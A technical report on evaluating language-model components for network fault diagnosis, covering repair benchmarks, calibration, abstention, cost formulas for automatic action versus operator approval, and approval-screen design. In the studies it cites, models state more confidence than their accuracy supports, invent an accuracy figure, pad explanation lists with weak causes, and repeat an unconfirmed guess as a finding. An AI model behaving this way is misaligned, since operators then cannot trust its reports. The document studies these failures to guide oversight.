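| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.7% | 70.2% | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8% | 64.1% | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.5% | 58.3% | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

GPT-5.2 scored about 77% on diagnosis but fully repaired only a quarter of the networks. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Opus had almost the same rate of full success, but Gemini's regression rate was three times Claude's. For a company considering automated repairs, that difference could matter more than the fix score.

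A regression rate of 8.6% refers to requirements and doesn't mean that 8.6% of repairs caused a new fault. A model can keep its rate low by repairing very little. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, had the lowest rate in the test, 2.0%, but its fix score was only 1.7%.

The repair scores come from the simulation. The explanation scores are less reliable because three language models assigned them, and two of those models, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, were also being evaluated.

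Cornetto is harder than much routine work. About two thirds of its scenarios combine two to eight errors, and the models often found some of them and stopped. Each model also had only one attempt, apart from a retry if the software couldn't read its answer. Protogeros and colleagues recommend a loop in which a verifier checks each proposal and the model tries again. A system built that way might score much higher, but their results don't show by how much.

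The models generally did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files, even though most of the extra text was irrelevant. But in the study of cloud faults, Riddell and colleagues often got better results after removing the records of calls between services. A company therefore has to test which data to give its component.

In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) tested models that act repeatedly on running software. HAProxy is a load balancer, a program that spreads incoming requests across servers. In each ten-minute run, roughly a third of the servers returned an error for 5% of requests. Every ten seconds, a language model read the error counts and could drain a server, restore it or change its share of the traffic. Conventional software enforced limits, such as one drain per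 step.

The researchers carried out 224 runs with 15 open-weight models small enough for a single graphics card. In 66.5% of runs, the servers that the model drained at some point were exactly the faulty ones. But only 30.4% of runs ended with exactly those servers out of use. In 83 of the 149 runs where the model had identified the right set, it had undone its decision by the end. A supplier could quote either percentage as the success rate.

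The test's design explains part of the drop. A drained server gets no new requests and so returns no errors, and the models' instructions were to restore traffic gradually after several intervals without errors. The faults were permanent, but the models had no way to detect this. Rack 7's link would have the same problem, because a link that carries no traffic loses no packets, and its counters would look healthy until someone sent test traffic across it.

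Most models above a certain size cut the errors that users saw by about 88%, but draining servers sent more traffic to the remaining ones and slowed some requests. In runs with the larger models, the slowest 5% of requests took at least 40.4 milliseconds, compared with 15.6 milliseconds without intervention. One configuration of a small model, Qwen3.5 2B, produced nearly eight times as many errors as doing nothing.

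Chauhan and Pendyala compared the models only with a controller that never acts. Healthy servers in the test never returned errors, so a one-line rule that drains any server with errors would have identified the faulty servers every time. The benchmark is useful evidence about how models behave in a control loop, but it doesn't show that this task needs a language model.

### What the tests cover, and how old they are

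| Test | Date | Best or main models | Diagnosis | Action | New faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | January 2026 | Qwen 3 (32B) | Yes | No | No |
| Protogeros and colleagues | April 2026 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4.5 Opus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tseng and colleagues | May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | No | No |
| Chauhan and Pendyala | August 2026 | Qwen3.5 4B, Gemma 4 E4B | Yes | Yes | Partly: slower requests, healthy servers drained |
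| Wu and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3-8B | Yes | No | No |

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. Cornetto, SADE and the cloud-fault study came out before those models, and the HAProxy and Wi-Fi tests used small ones. The scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do, so a company planning to use one would need to run its own tests. The gap between diagnosis and clean repair may have narrowed since April, but a high diagnosis score for a new model wouldn't show that it had.

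### Does 90% confidence mean 90% right?

Many components attach a confidence figure to each recommendation. The figure is useful if it has good calibration, meaning that it agrees with the results: of the recommendations given 90% confidence, 90% are right. Suppose the company checks 200 past recommendations to drain a link and groups them by stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Share right | Gap |
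|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 88 | 88% | 7 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of recommendations in each group:

*(100 × 7 + 60 × 10 + 40 × 5) / 200 = 7.5 percentage points*

The component is overconfident in the top two groups and slightly underconfident in the third. If the company had automated every drain rated at 95% confidence, it would have expected 5 wrong drains but had 12.

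A low calibration error doesn't make a component useful. In the example, 156 of the 200 recommendations are right, or 78%. A component that attached "78%" to every recommendation would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help operators tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Small groups also make the measurement less reliable. The bottom group has only 40 recommendations, so chance could move the share that are right by about 15 points either way, and the 5-point gap there may be due to chance.

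The company should calculate the error separately for each class of decisions. If the component is overconfident about draining routers and underconfident about draining links, the two errors can cancel out in a combined figure. The company also has to know whether the percentage refers to the diagnosis or the action. "95% confident that the module is faulty" refers to the diagnosis, and draining the link could still be the wrong action if the rack has no spare capacity.

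A language model can produce a confidence percentage on request, but it generates that number the same way as the rest of its answer. The company has to compare these percentages with actual results before it relies on them or shows them to operators. Bilal and colleagues include calibration in their proposed framework for evaluating operations agents. The scores in Cornetto, *PropLLM* and the cloud-fault study don't measure calibration, so a company can't use them to decide whether to trust these models' confidence percentages.

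### Stopping when the evidence is too thin

Sometimes the correct output is no recommendation, which researchers call abstention. If rack 7's light readings are missing and the loss counters at the two ends don't match, the component should report that it can't identify the fault and list the data needed to identify it.

To measure how well the component recognizes insufficient evidence, engineers can take 100 past faults and remove the decisive evidence from 50 of them. Suppose the component stops in 42 of those 50 cases (a rate of 0.84) and in 6 of the 50 unaltered cases (0.12). The difference between the rates, 0.72, is a simple score for how well the component tells the two situations apart. A component that stopped at random would score about zero.

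The company still needs both rates, because very different components can have the same score:

| Component | Stops when evidence is insufficient | Stops when evidence is sufficient | Difference | Guesses on thin evidence | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 0.72 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 50 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0.72 | 0 | 14 |
| C | 36 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.72 | 14 | 0 |

Component B makes a recommendation only when it has enough evidence, but it leaves operators more faults to diagnose themselves. Component C never leaves them a fault unnecessarily, but it makes 14 recommendations without enough evidence. B would be the better choice for draining routers automatically, while C might be acceptable for advice that an operator checks anyway.

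The rates also have to be applied to the real mix of faults, which is unlikely to be half and half. Suppose 100 of the next 1,000 faults have insufficient evidence. Component A would stop in 84 of those and guess in 16. It would also stop in 108 of the other 900, so more than half of its 192 stops would be needless. Operators who see this every day may start to treat even justified stops as a nuisance.

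The published tests provide little evidence of how reliably models hold back when no action is needed or the evidence is incomplete. Every Cornetto scenario has at least one error to repair. In the HAProxy test the models could choose to do nothing, but no case had only healthy servers, so the results don't show how often the models would have drained a server unnecessarily. Wu and colleagues did include normal operation, and PropLLM identified it without error, but this doesn't show whether it can detect when the evidence about a faulty network is incomplete.

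In the cloud-fault study, the models had to give three explanations even if the evidence supported only one or two. Riddell and colleagues observed that the models often added weak ones to fill the list. A company can avoid this problem by allowing its own component to return an empty answer.

### From replayed incidents to the live network

The company can test a component in four environments, starting where mistakes are cheapest. Each can reveal problems that the one before it can't.

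| Environment | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed incidents | Diagnosis, calibration and stopping on the company's own past faults | What would have happened after a different action |
| Sandbox (a simulated or emulated network) | Whether a repair works and what else it breaks, including for rare faults | Anything that the simulation leaves out |
| Live testbed | Effects of real delays, load and equipment behaviour | Effects on real customers and at full scale |
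| Limited production | Results on the faults that actually occur | Results on faults too rare to occur during the trial |

In a replay, the component should receive only the information that was available when the fault occurred. A ticket for rack 7 may end with the technician's note "replaced optical module". If the component can read that note, the test doesn't measure whether it can diagnose the fault. Mistakes in old tickets also carry over into replays. If the operator drained the link and the losses stopped, the ticket may list the module as the cause even though the fibre was at fault.

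A sandbox lets the company try actions that nobody took at the time. For example, the company can drain router B in the sandbox while rack 12 is short of a link and see what happens to the traffic. But the result is only as accurate as the simulation. Cornetto, for instance, checks each repair with the network in one state, so it doesn't test whether the repaired network would still work if another link failed. Its simulator also works from configuration files, so it would not reproduce a module that fails only when hot.

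Timing problems are much more likely to show up in a live testbed, which uses real equipment or software with artificial traffic. In the HAProxy test, the model GPT-OSS 20B had ten seconds for each decision. At its highest reasoning setting, it typically took 18 seconds and completed fewer than half of the planned steps. The median reduction in errors at that setting was 74%, compared with about 88% at the lower settings. A replay that waits for each answer would not have shown the effect of this delay, and might even have made the slower setting look better.

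In limited production, the component works on a small part of the real network, perhaps four of the 32 racks. At first it can record what it would have recommended while operators work as usual. Next it can give advice, and later carry out approved drains. The results are more realistic than those of any test, but incomplete. If an operator rejects a proposal to drain router B, the company never learns whether the drain would have worked. And even if several months of successful link drains are enough for the company to automate them, they are little evidence of how the component would handle a failing board if no board failed in that time. For such faults, the company still has to rely on the sandbox and the testbed.

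## Calculating when automatic action costs less than waiting for approval

Once a network company has measured how often a class of recommendations is right, it can calculate whether an operator's approval is worth the wait. Asking for approval delays every repair, but it stops some of the wrong ones.

### Expected loss with and without approval

The calculation uses four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the recommendation is right, meaning that the action suits the fault and breaks nothing else
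- *W*, the cost of carrying out a wrong action
- *D*, the cost of the delay while the recommendation waits for approval
- *r*, the operator's catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects or corrects.

If the system acts automatically, the company loses *W* whenever the recommendation is wrong. The expected loss, which is the average over many such cases, is

*automatic action = (1 − p)W*

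With approval, the company pays *D* every time. A wrong action still goes ahead if the recommendation is wrong and the operator misses the mistake:

*approval = D + (1 − p)(1 − r)W*

Automatic action is cheaper if the first amount is smaller than the second. Subtracting *(1 − p)(1 − r)W* from both leaves

*(1 − p)rW < D*

The left side is the average loss that the operator prevents, and the right side is the price of asking. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

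*p > 1 − D/(rW)*

*W* should include only the harm that the company would have avoided by catching the mistake. It should exclude the cost of finding the right repair after a wrong recommendation, because the company pays that cost whether the system acts automatically or waits for approval.

### The link and the router compared

The amounts here are illustrative. Suppose the fault on rack 7's link costs 200 euros a minute and approval takes 10 minutes, so *D* is 2,000 euros. The operator catches 80% of wrong recommendations. Draining the link by mistake costs 10,000 euros, and draining router B by mistake costs 100,000.

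| | Drain the link | Drain router B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for *p* | 1 − 2,000/8,000 = 0.75 | 1 − 2,000/80,000 = 0.975 |
| Automatic action at *p* = 0.95 | 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 euros | 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000 euros |
| Approval at *p* = 0.95 | 2,000 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,100 euros | 2,000 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 100,000 = 3,000 euros |
| Cheaper option | Automatic action | Approval |

The component is equally reliable in both columns, but a mistake with the router costs ten times as much, so the company should automate the link drain and require approval for the router action.

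A company can't simply use a supplier's accuracy figure as *p*. The earlier component had 90% diagnostic accuracy but made only 75 clean repairs in 100, so its *p* is 0.75. At that value, acting automatically on the link and waiting for approval each cost 2,500 euros. A company that used 0.9 would wrongly expect automatic action to save 1,200 euros each time.

*D* also excludes the time before the system makes a recommendation. *Ordered Chaos* (2026), a paper on spreading traffic over several paths, cites production measurements in which locating packet losses between switches, or between the cards inside them, took about 161 minutes on average. At 200 euros a minute, that is 32,200 euros, 16 times the cost of waiting for approval. Halving the search time therefore saves far more than skipping the wait, even if an operator still has to approve the action.

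### When operators miss most mistakes

If the catch rate is only 0.2, approval for the router costs 2,000 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 100,000 = 6,000 euros, compared with 5,000 euros for automatic action. The threshold falls from 0.975 to 0.9.

The formula favours automatic action here only because waiting for approval has become worse, since the recommendations have not improved. For the link, the threshold falls to zero at a catch rate of 0.2, and at any lower rate the formula favours automatic action even if every recommendation is wrong.

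The company must therefore compare both options with manual work and with doing nothing. Suppose an operator who diagnoses the fault from scratch takes 15 minutes and drains the router wrongly in 1% of cases. If nobody drains the router, a technician repairs the fault after two hours.

| Option for router B (*p* = 0.95, *r* = 0.2) | Fault costs 200 euros a minute | Fault costs 20 euros a minute |
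|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros |
| Approval | 6,000 euros | 4,200 euros |
| Manual diagnosis and repair | 4,000 euros | 1,300 euros |
| Leave the fault for the technician | 24,000 euros | 2,400 euros |

Manual work is cheapest in both columns. With the milder fault, even doing nothing costs less than half as much as automatic action. The costs in the first two rows would be slightly higher if they included the manual diagnosis that follows a wrong recommendation. But the company may do better to improve the review than to abandon it, because at the original catch rate of 0.8, approval for the serious fault costs 3,000 euros, which is less than manual work.

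### Rejecting a good recommendation

Operators also reject recommendations that are right. Let *f* be the share of right recommendations they reject and *G* the cost of each such rejection. Approval then costs

*D + (1 − p)(1 − r)W + pfG*

and automatic action is cheaper when

*p > (rW − D) / (rW + fG)*

Suppose operators reject one correct recommendation in ten and then need another 30 minutes to reach the same answer, so *G* is 6,000 euros. These rejections add 570 euros to the cost of approval at *p* = 0.95. The threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.70 for the link and from 0.975 to about 0.968 for the router, so neither decision changes. Automatic action would become cheaper for the router only if operators rejected more than a third of correct recommendations.

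The company has to measure *f* together with the catch rate, because an operator who rejects everything catches every mistake but makes the component useless.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

The threshold is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for programs that sort inputs into categories. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that under this rule, the program should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of refusing to answer divided by the cost of an error. For the network company, *c* is *D/(rW)*.

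The rule depends only on which side of the threshold *p* falls, so the company needs a precise estimate only when *p* is close to the threshold. The decision for the link is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96, but a change of one percentage point can alter the decision for the router.

Researchers now call this approach selective prediction. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), when the model abstains, the case goes to a human expert or a stronger model, or more data is collected. A related method, learning to defer, also takes the expert's ability into account. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), if the two kinds of error cost the same and deferring is free, the best rule is to hand over a case when the person is more likely than the model to be right.

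An operator who is less accurate than the component on average may still judge a particular case better, for example because they know that a technician is working on router B this morning. But handing the whole decision to the operator can waste the component's evidence. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a system that combines its own evidence with a fact from the expert is more accurate than either alone. The component could prompt the operator with "Is anyone working on router B?" and use the answer to revise its recommendation.

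An earlier human-factors paper, *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), used a similar calculation to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures. It considered each one's rates of missed failures and false alarms, the cost of each error, and how often failures occur. With approval, by contrast, the person checks the machine's decision.

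The 2026 paper *Knowing When to Ask for Help* considers a junior language-model agent that can pass its task to a senior one. At the last step, the junior should pass the task on if its chance of being right is below *q − γ/L*, where *q* is the senior's chance of being right, *γ* is the cost of passing the task on and *L* is the loss from an error. With *q* at 0.99 and the router's costs, the threshold is 0.97. This rule suits an expert who solves the case from scratch. The network formula uses a catch rate instead because an operator who starts from the component's proposal may repeat its mistake.

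### Costs and catch rates that change during the day

If three proposals are already waiting and each takes 10 minutes to review, the next one waits 40 minutes for approval and *D* rises to 8,000 euros. Approval for the router then costs 9,000 euros, compared with 5,000 for automatic action. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this problem by making the cost of deferring depend on the experts' current workload.

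Queues are longest during large incidents, when spare capacity is short and the evidence is confusing. The company would be mistaken to update *D* but keep yesterday's values for *p* and *W*, because the formula would then favour draining routers automatically when mistakes are more likely and more harmful.

The catch rate also changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy varies with accumulated work, and reports better results than methods that assume constant accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) instead estimates the expert's current reliability from recent results. A network company could use a separate catch rate for the end of a night shift, but only if it has enough known mistakes from those hours to measure one.

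The harm a wrong action does depends on what else has failed. *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (2023) describes a simplified version of a real incident at a cloud provider. Operators had taken a link out of service because it corrupted some packets, and then a fibre cut elsewhere caused congestion. An existing repair system would have disabled the congested link or switch, leaving the slowest connections with about 3.2 megabits per second. Restoring the first, slightly faulty link would have given them 14.2.

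### Errors that repeat across devices

The formula calculates the cost of one decision at a time, so it understates the risk if the same fault can cause several wrong decisions. Suppose a software update makes the light readings too low on three of rack 7's four links. At 03:00 there is little traffic, so each drain passes the capacity check and the system drains all three links. When traffic rises in the morning, the remaining link can't carry it, and the loss is 200,000 euros.

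If the three drains are priced separately, automatic action has an expected loss of 1,500 euros, against 6,300 for approval. But if there is a 5% chance that all three are wrong together, the expected loss from automatic action is 0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000 euros. Approval then costs 8,000 euros, made up of 6,000 for the delays and 2,000 for the cases in which the operator misses the shared error. Approval is now cheaper, although each recommendation is still right 95% of the time. A limit on simultaneous drains would reduce the loss, and the company should recalculate *W* after setting one.

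Errors can also repeat when a system treats its own earlier output as new evidence. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes this problem in CoreSec, which identifies the causes of network incidents in Microsoft's Azure data centres. When CoreSec identified a switch as the cause, other systems recorded that finding in their health summaries. Early versions of CoreSec then used those summaries as further evidence against the same switch. This sometimes hid unrelated failures for hours, so the engineers excluded the summaries from the decision.

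*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this kind of spread to the cost calculation. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* how fast that harm grows as more actions go unreviewed. The average cost per action is

*(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)*

If harm starts below the cost of a review, the cheapest share to automate is *(c − h)/(2βh)*, up to a maximum of 1. For the link, *c* is 2,000 euros and *h* is 500. If *β* is 3, reviewing every drain and reviewing none both cost 2,000 euros per drain, while reviewing half costs 1,625. The model assumes that reviewers catch every mistake, and the company would have to guess *β*, so the model is more useful for showing that a mixture can be cheapest than for choosing the exact share.

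### Rare losses and other people's losses

An average *W* of 100,000 euros could come from 99 wrong router drains that cost 20,000 each and one that costs 8 million. A company with only ten wrong drains on record has about a 90% chance of never having had an expensive one. It would set *W* at 20,000, get a threshold of 0.875, and automate an action that should need approval. Simulations of bad cases are therefore more useful for estimating *W* than a short record of past mistakes.

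Even when the average cost is calculated correctly, a company may refuse a small chance of a loss it could not survive. Sheridan and Parasuraman also consider criteria other than expected value. One such criterion rules out any automatic action whose worst plausible loss exceeds a fixed amount, whatever its average cost.

Customers may bear most of the loss from a wrong action. Suppose a wrong router drain costs the company 10,000 euros in refunds and costs its customers 90,000. If the company counts only the refunds, it will automate the drain and save an average of 1,600 euros each time, but its customers' expected loss will rise from 900 euros to 4,500. Leaving customers' losses out of *D* understates the cost of delay, so the system asks for approval too often.

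Emergency calls are even harder to include in this calculation because there is no agreed monetary value for a failed call. The company can exclude some actions from automation. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) excludes changes to high-voltage switches and emergency stops, however confident the system is. But if a fault is already blocking emergency calls, waiting for approval also harms callers. The company would do better to compare how many minutes of emergency service are likely to be lost by acting automatically and by waiting.

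If the company can't agree on costs, it can set a maximum error rate and automate as many actions as that limit allows. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends this approach and gives the example of an autopilot, where costs would be hard to set. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats it as one of three models. Of the other two, one minimises cost and the other minimises errors while handling a required share of cases.

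For example, of the 200 link drains in the earlier calibration check, the 100 with 95% stated confidence were wrong 12% of the time. Adding the 60 with 80% confidence raises the error rate to 19%. Under a 15% limit, the company would automate only the 95% group. Since an error rate doesn't account for the cost of each error, the company would need a much stricter limit for routers than for links.

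### Overconfident recommendations

The formula works with the component's stated confidence only if that confidence is well calibrated. Suppose the component assigns 98% confidence to its recommendations to drain a router, but only 91% of them are right. The company automates the drains because it expects automatic action to cost 2,000 euros and approval 2,400. At 91% accuracy, the expected costs are actually 9,000 and 3,800 euros, so waiting for approval would cost less.

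In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a constant bias in confidence shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. With seven points of overconfidence, a rule set at 97.5% acts on recommendations that have only a 90.5% chance of being right. Their formula is the network formula with *r* = 1, because they assume that escalating always produces the right answer.

They also tested how well eight language models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, make this decision. The models predicted recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini's average estimated accuracy of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high,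 and these errors mostly cancelled out.

The models also differed in how much accuracy they required before acting, and larger models did not consistently require more. When a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice in 62% of cases. This rose to 64% when it was given the costs, and to 79% when it could also reason at length. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it chose correctly almost every time, but only if the prompt included the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it used an invented one and chose correctly in about 84% of cases.

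These are small or older models, and none of the tasks involved a network. Still, a company has little reason to ask an agent whether it should act, because conventional software can do the arithmetic using the accuracy the company has measured for each class. Separate thresholds for different classes may also help when estimates are poor, a remedy that *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) credits to earlier work on Chow's rule.

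### Tests in network and cloud operations

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to assign confidence scores to proposed causes of cloud incidents, based on past incidents, so that engineers can decide which to follow. GPT-4 found the right cause in 43.4% of incidents. An action with *p* = 0.434 would need approval even for the link.

CoreSec uses rules about evidence, rather than a confidence threshold, to decide whether to name a cause. The rules specify which signals must be present and which are enough on their own. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, CoreSec names no cause, blocks automatic repair and sends the incident to an engineer with a summary. Gaikwad and Pandey report that false positives fell to below 1% over more than 700,000 incidents, from 18–22% under the previous system, which always named a cause. About 0.1% of incidents led to a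 wrong repair.

Most of that improvement must come from better use of the evidence rather than from abstention, since CoreSec abstained in 10% of incidents at first and 1.5% later. The engineers who judged the causes could see CoreSec's answers, which may have influenced them, but wrongly triggered repairs and customer complaints also fell. Operators told the researchers that disproving a confident wrong answer takes 20 minutes, so wrong advice can have a cost like *W* even when nobody carries it out.

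Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tested an adjustable threshold. Their system, GuardedAct, simulates each repair that a language model proposes and estimates its blast radius, *B*. It then calculates

*rollback confidence = 1 − (B/Bmax)(1 − reversibility)*

where *Bmax* is the largest blast radius among the proposals for that incident. GuardedAct carries out an action if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise asks a person. The researchers ran 500 trials with five kinds of fault in a test application:

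| Threshold | Harm rate | Recovered within five minutes | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.55 | Below 4% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.7 | Below 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.9 | Below 2% | 65% | 80% |

If the harm rate is a share of incidents, which the paper doesn't make clear, raising the setting from 0.3 to 0.9 sends 75 more incidents in every 100 to a person and prevents about 10 harmful actions. That is about 7.5 extra reviews per harmful action prevented, so the stricter setting is worthwhile if a wrong action costs more than about 7.5 times as much as a delay. In the running example, a wrong action costs 5 times as much as a delay for the link and 50 times as much for the router, so only the router would justify the stricter setting.

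Comparing the score with the expected-loss formula reveals two problems. First, the score leaves out the chance that the diagnosis is right, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct can automatically carry out a harmless-looking action on the wrong service. Second, they give configuration rollbacks a reversibility of 0.9, so a rollback always scores at least 0.9 and would never need approval at the default threshold of 0.6, however many services it affected.

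## Presenting a recommendation to the operator

Operators often have only a few minutes to judge a recommendation that needs their approval. How often they catch a wrong one depends partly on what the screen shows. If it shows only the conclusion, they have to trust it or repeat the whole diagnosis. Showing the evidence as well lets them check the doubtful part.

### What belongs on the screen

Suppose that at 03:10 the system proposes draining rack 7's link to router B. A drain like this normally runs automatically, but a neighbouring port on router B has started to show errors, so the evidence is mixed and the system asks for approval. A poor request could look like this:

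> **Network anomaly: rack 7**
>
> AI analysis indicates an optical fault. Confidence: 95%.
>
> Recommended action: isolate the affected device.
>
> Approve / Reject

"The affected device" could mean the optical module or the whole of router B, so the operator doesn't know which drain would follow. The 95% could refer to the diagnosis or to the action. A better request for the same fault would be:

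| | |
|---|---|
| **Proposed action** | **Drain the link between rack 7 and router B** |
| Exact change | Rack 7 switch, port 2, and router B, port 7: raise routing cost from 10 to 65,535, wait until the link is empty, shut both ports |
| Evidence for | One packet in 1,000 lost since 03:00 (counters at both ends, read 03:09). Light arriving at rack 7 is a fifth of normal (module sensor, 03:08) |
| Other possible cause | A failing board in router B. Draining the link would leave the board in service |
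| Evidence against | Port 8 on the same board has logged errors since 02:50. Ports 5 and 6 have sent no readings since 02:30 |
| Past results | 88 of 100 link drains with this confidence were right. Only 5 of the 100 had errors on a neighbouring port, and 3 of those 5 were right |
| Effect on traffic | Rack 7 keeps 300 Gb/s. It uses 150 now and should reach 240 at 09:00. If a second link fails, 200 Gb/s won't be enough at that hour. No change for other racks |
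| To undo | Reopen both ports, send test traffic, restore routing cost to 10. About three minutes |
| Time | Nothing happens without approval. The request goes to a second operator at 03:20 |
| Choices | Approve / Test port 8 first / Reject |

A recommendation should show the exact command the system will run, because the summary can be right while the command is wrong. If the summary correctly lists port 7 but the command shuts down port 8, the operator can catch the mistake only by seeing the command.

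Evidence needs a time and a source, or the operator may mistake a guess for a measurement. *NetAssistant* (Wang, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at ByteDance in which a user asked the network chatbot why a core service had slowed down. The chatbot found packet loss and delays between regions, as well as a recent configuration change. The network team already suspected that change, and the chatbot repeated the team's initial conclusion as its answer. The actual cause was an older mistake in another device's routing rules. A label such as "network team's first guess, unconfirmed" would have warned the user.

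The screen should also show gaps in the data. In another ByteDance case, a switch went down but the alarm for unreachable switches came two hours late, because the check tested only the switch's management port, which kept answering for a while after the switch had stopped carrying traffic. An accurate status at that point would have been "management port answers" rather than the misleading "switch reachable". The screen for rack 7 should likewise show that ports 5 and 6 are silent, because an operator who saw only the error on port 8 could assume that the other ports were healthy.

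The other possible cause is most useful if it comes with a way to test it, so the request offers a test of port 8. The field should also allow "none found", followed by a list of what the component checked, so that the component doesn't have to invent a weak alternative.

### A ranked list of suspects

If several devices could be at fault, a ranked list shows the operator which one to check next when the first answer is wrong. Alibaba Cloud uses such a list in BiAn, a language-model system for its network of 87 data centres. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* that Alibaba's older automation resolves 2,377 anomalies in a typical week and leaves 202 incidents to operators. An incident produces 26 megabytes of alerts on average, and finding its cause often takes more than ten minutes.

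BiAn works in these steps:

1. The monitoring system picks six suspect devices, mainly by how many alerts each has.

2. Language models summarise the alerts from 11 monitoring tools and check each device for seven kinds of anomaly, such as congestion or a connection that keeps dropping.

3. Another model gives each device a score for how likely it is to be the faulty one. The scores add up to 1.

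4. If no device stands out, BiAn drops the least likely ones, adds a map of their connections and a timeline of events, and scores the rest again.

5. The operator receives the ranking with explanations, checks it against the data and decides what to do.

The whole process takes about 30 seconds, which is less than operators usually need to get online after an alert. In one incident, two routers had equal scores until BiAn added the map, which made one the more likely source. Operators took further measurements and confirmed within three minutes that a circuit board in that router had failed.

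Wang and colleagues tested BiAn on 357 past incidents and compared it with Hot Device, an existing Alibaba tool that ranks devices by their number of alerts:

| | Faulty device ranked first | In the top two | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiAn | 95.5% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Hot Device | 86.3% | 88.9% | 93.0% |

When BiAn's first choice was wrong, its second was right about two thirds of the time. For Hot Device the figure was only about a fifth, so a list isn't automatically better than a single answer. (A version of BiAn rebuilt around a smaller model did much worse in the Wi-Fi test described earlier.)

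During ten months of live use, Alibaba also compared operators who used BiAn with operators who investigated the same incidents manually. Operators with BiAn found the cause 20.5% faster on average, and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents. This is better evidence than a replay, but different people handled each incident with and without BiAn. The operators with BiAn were also shadowing the on-call team, and may have worked differently because they were not responsible for the repair.

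BiAn saved operators the most time in high-risk incidents, where it was also least reliable. Its accuracy in these incidents fell below 90% because many incidents at once made the data noisier. Wang and colleagues don't report how often operators noticed that the first-ranked device was wrong, so the trial doesn't show how well they checked BiAn's ranking.

The screen should also show BiAn's limits. BiAn assumes that one device is at fault, but the six suspects don't always include that device. The monitoring system originally included it in just over 98% of incidents, and later in 99%, so the list needs a "none of these" option. BiAn also doesn't handle link faults yet, so it could help with a failing board in router B but not with a bad fibre to rack 7.

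### Ranking actions by their effect on traffic

An operator with a list of suspected causes still has to choose a repair. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes SWARM, a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Southern California that ranks repairs by how they would affect users' connections.

SWARM takes as input a map of the network, the location and severity of the fault, statistics about normal traffic, any earlier repairs still in place, and a list of candidate actions. For each action, it generates many random samples of the traffic and the paths it could take. It then estimates the speed of long transfers and the completion time of short ones, and ranks the actions by whichever measure the company has chosen.

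The results can contradict a rule that looks sensible. One large cloud provider shuts down any link that loses more than about one packet in a million, provided that at least half of the switch's links to the rest of the network still work. In a simplified example, Namyar and colleagues applied this rule to a link losing about one packet in 100,000. Shutting it down congested the other links, so the speed that 99% of connections exceeded fell from about 15 megabits per second to 3.6. If the link had been losing one packet in 100, shutting it down might have been the best choice.

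Rack 7's link loses one packet in 1,000, which lies between those two cases. "Three of four links are healthy" is therefore not enough for the operator to judge the drain. A list of actions with their predicted effects would be more useful:

| Action | Rack 7 at 09:00 | Other racks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the link | 240 of 300 Gb/s in use | No change | A failing board would stay in service |
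| Drain router B | 240 of 300 Gb/s in use | Rack 12 is 50 Gb/s short; the rest lose a quarter of their capacity | Harms rack 12 at once |
| Wait for a technician | 240 of 400 Gb/s in use, with loss on one link | No change | Slow applications until the repair |

The third row matters because waiting can be the best option. In tests with two links corrupting packets, SWARM chose to take no action on the second fault in more than 35% of cases. In two cases it also restored the first faulty link, which it had disabled, because the network needed the capacity.

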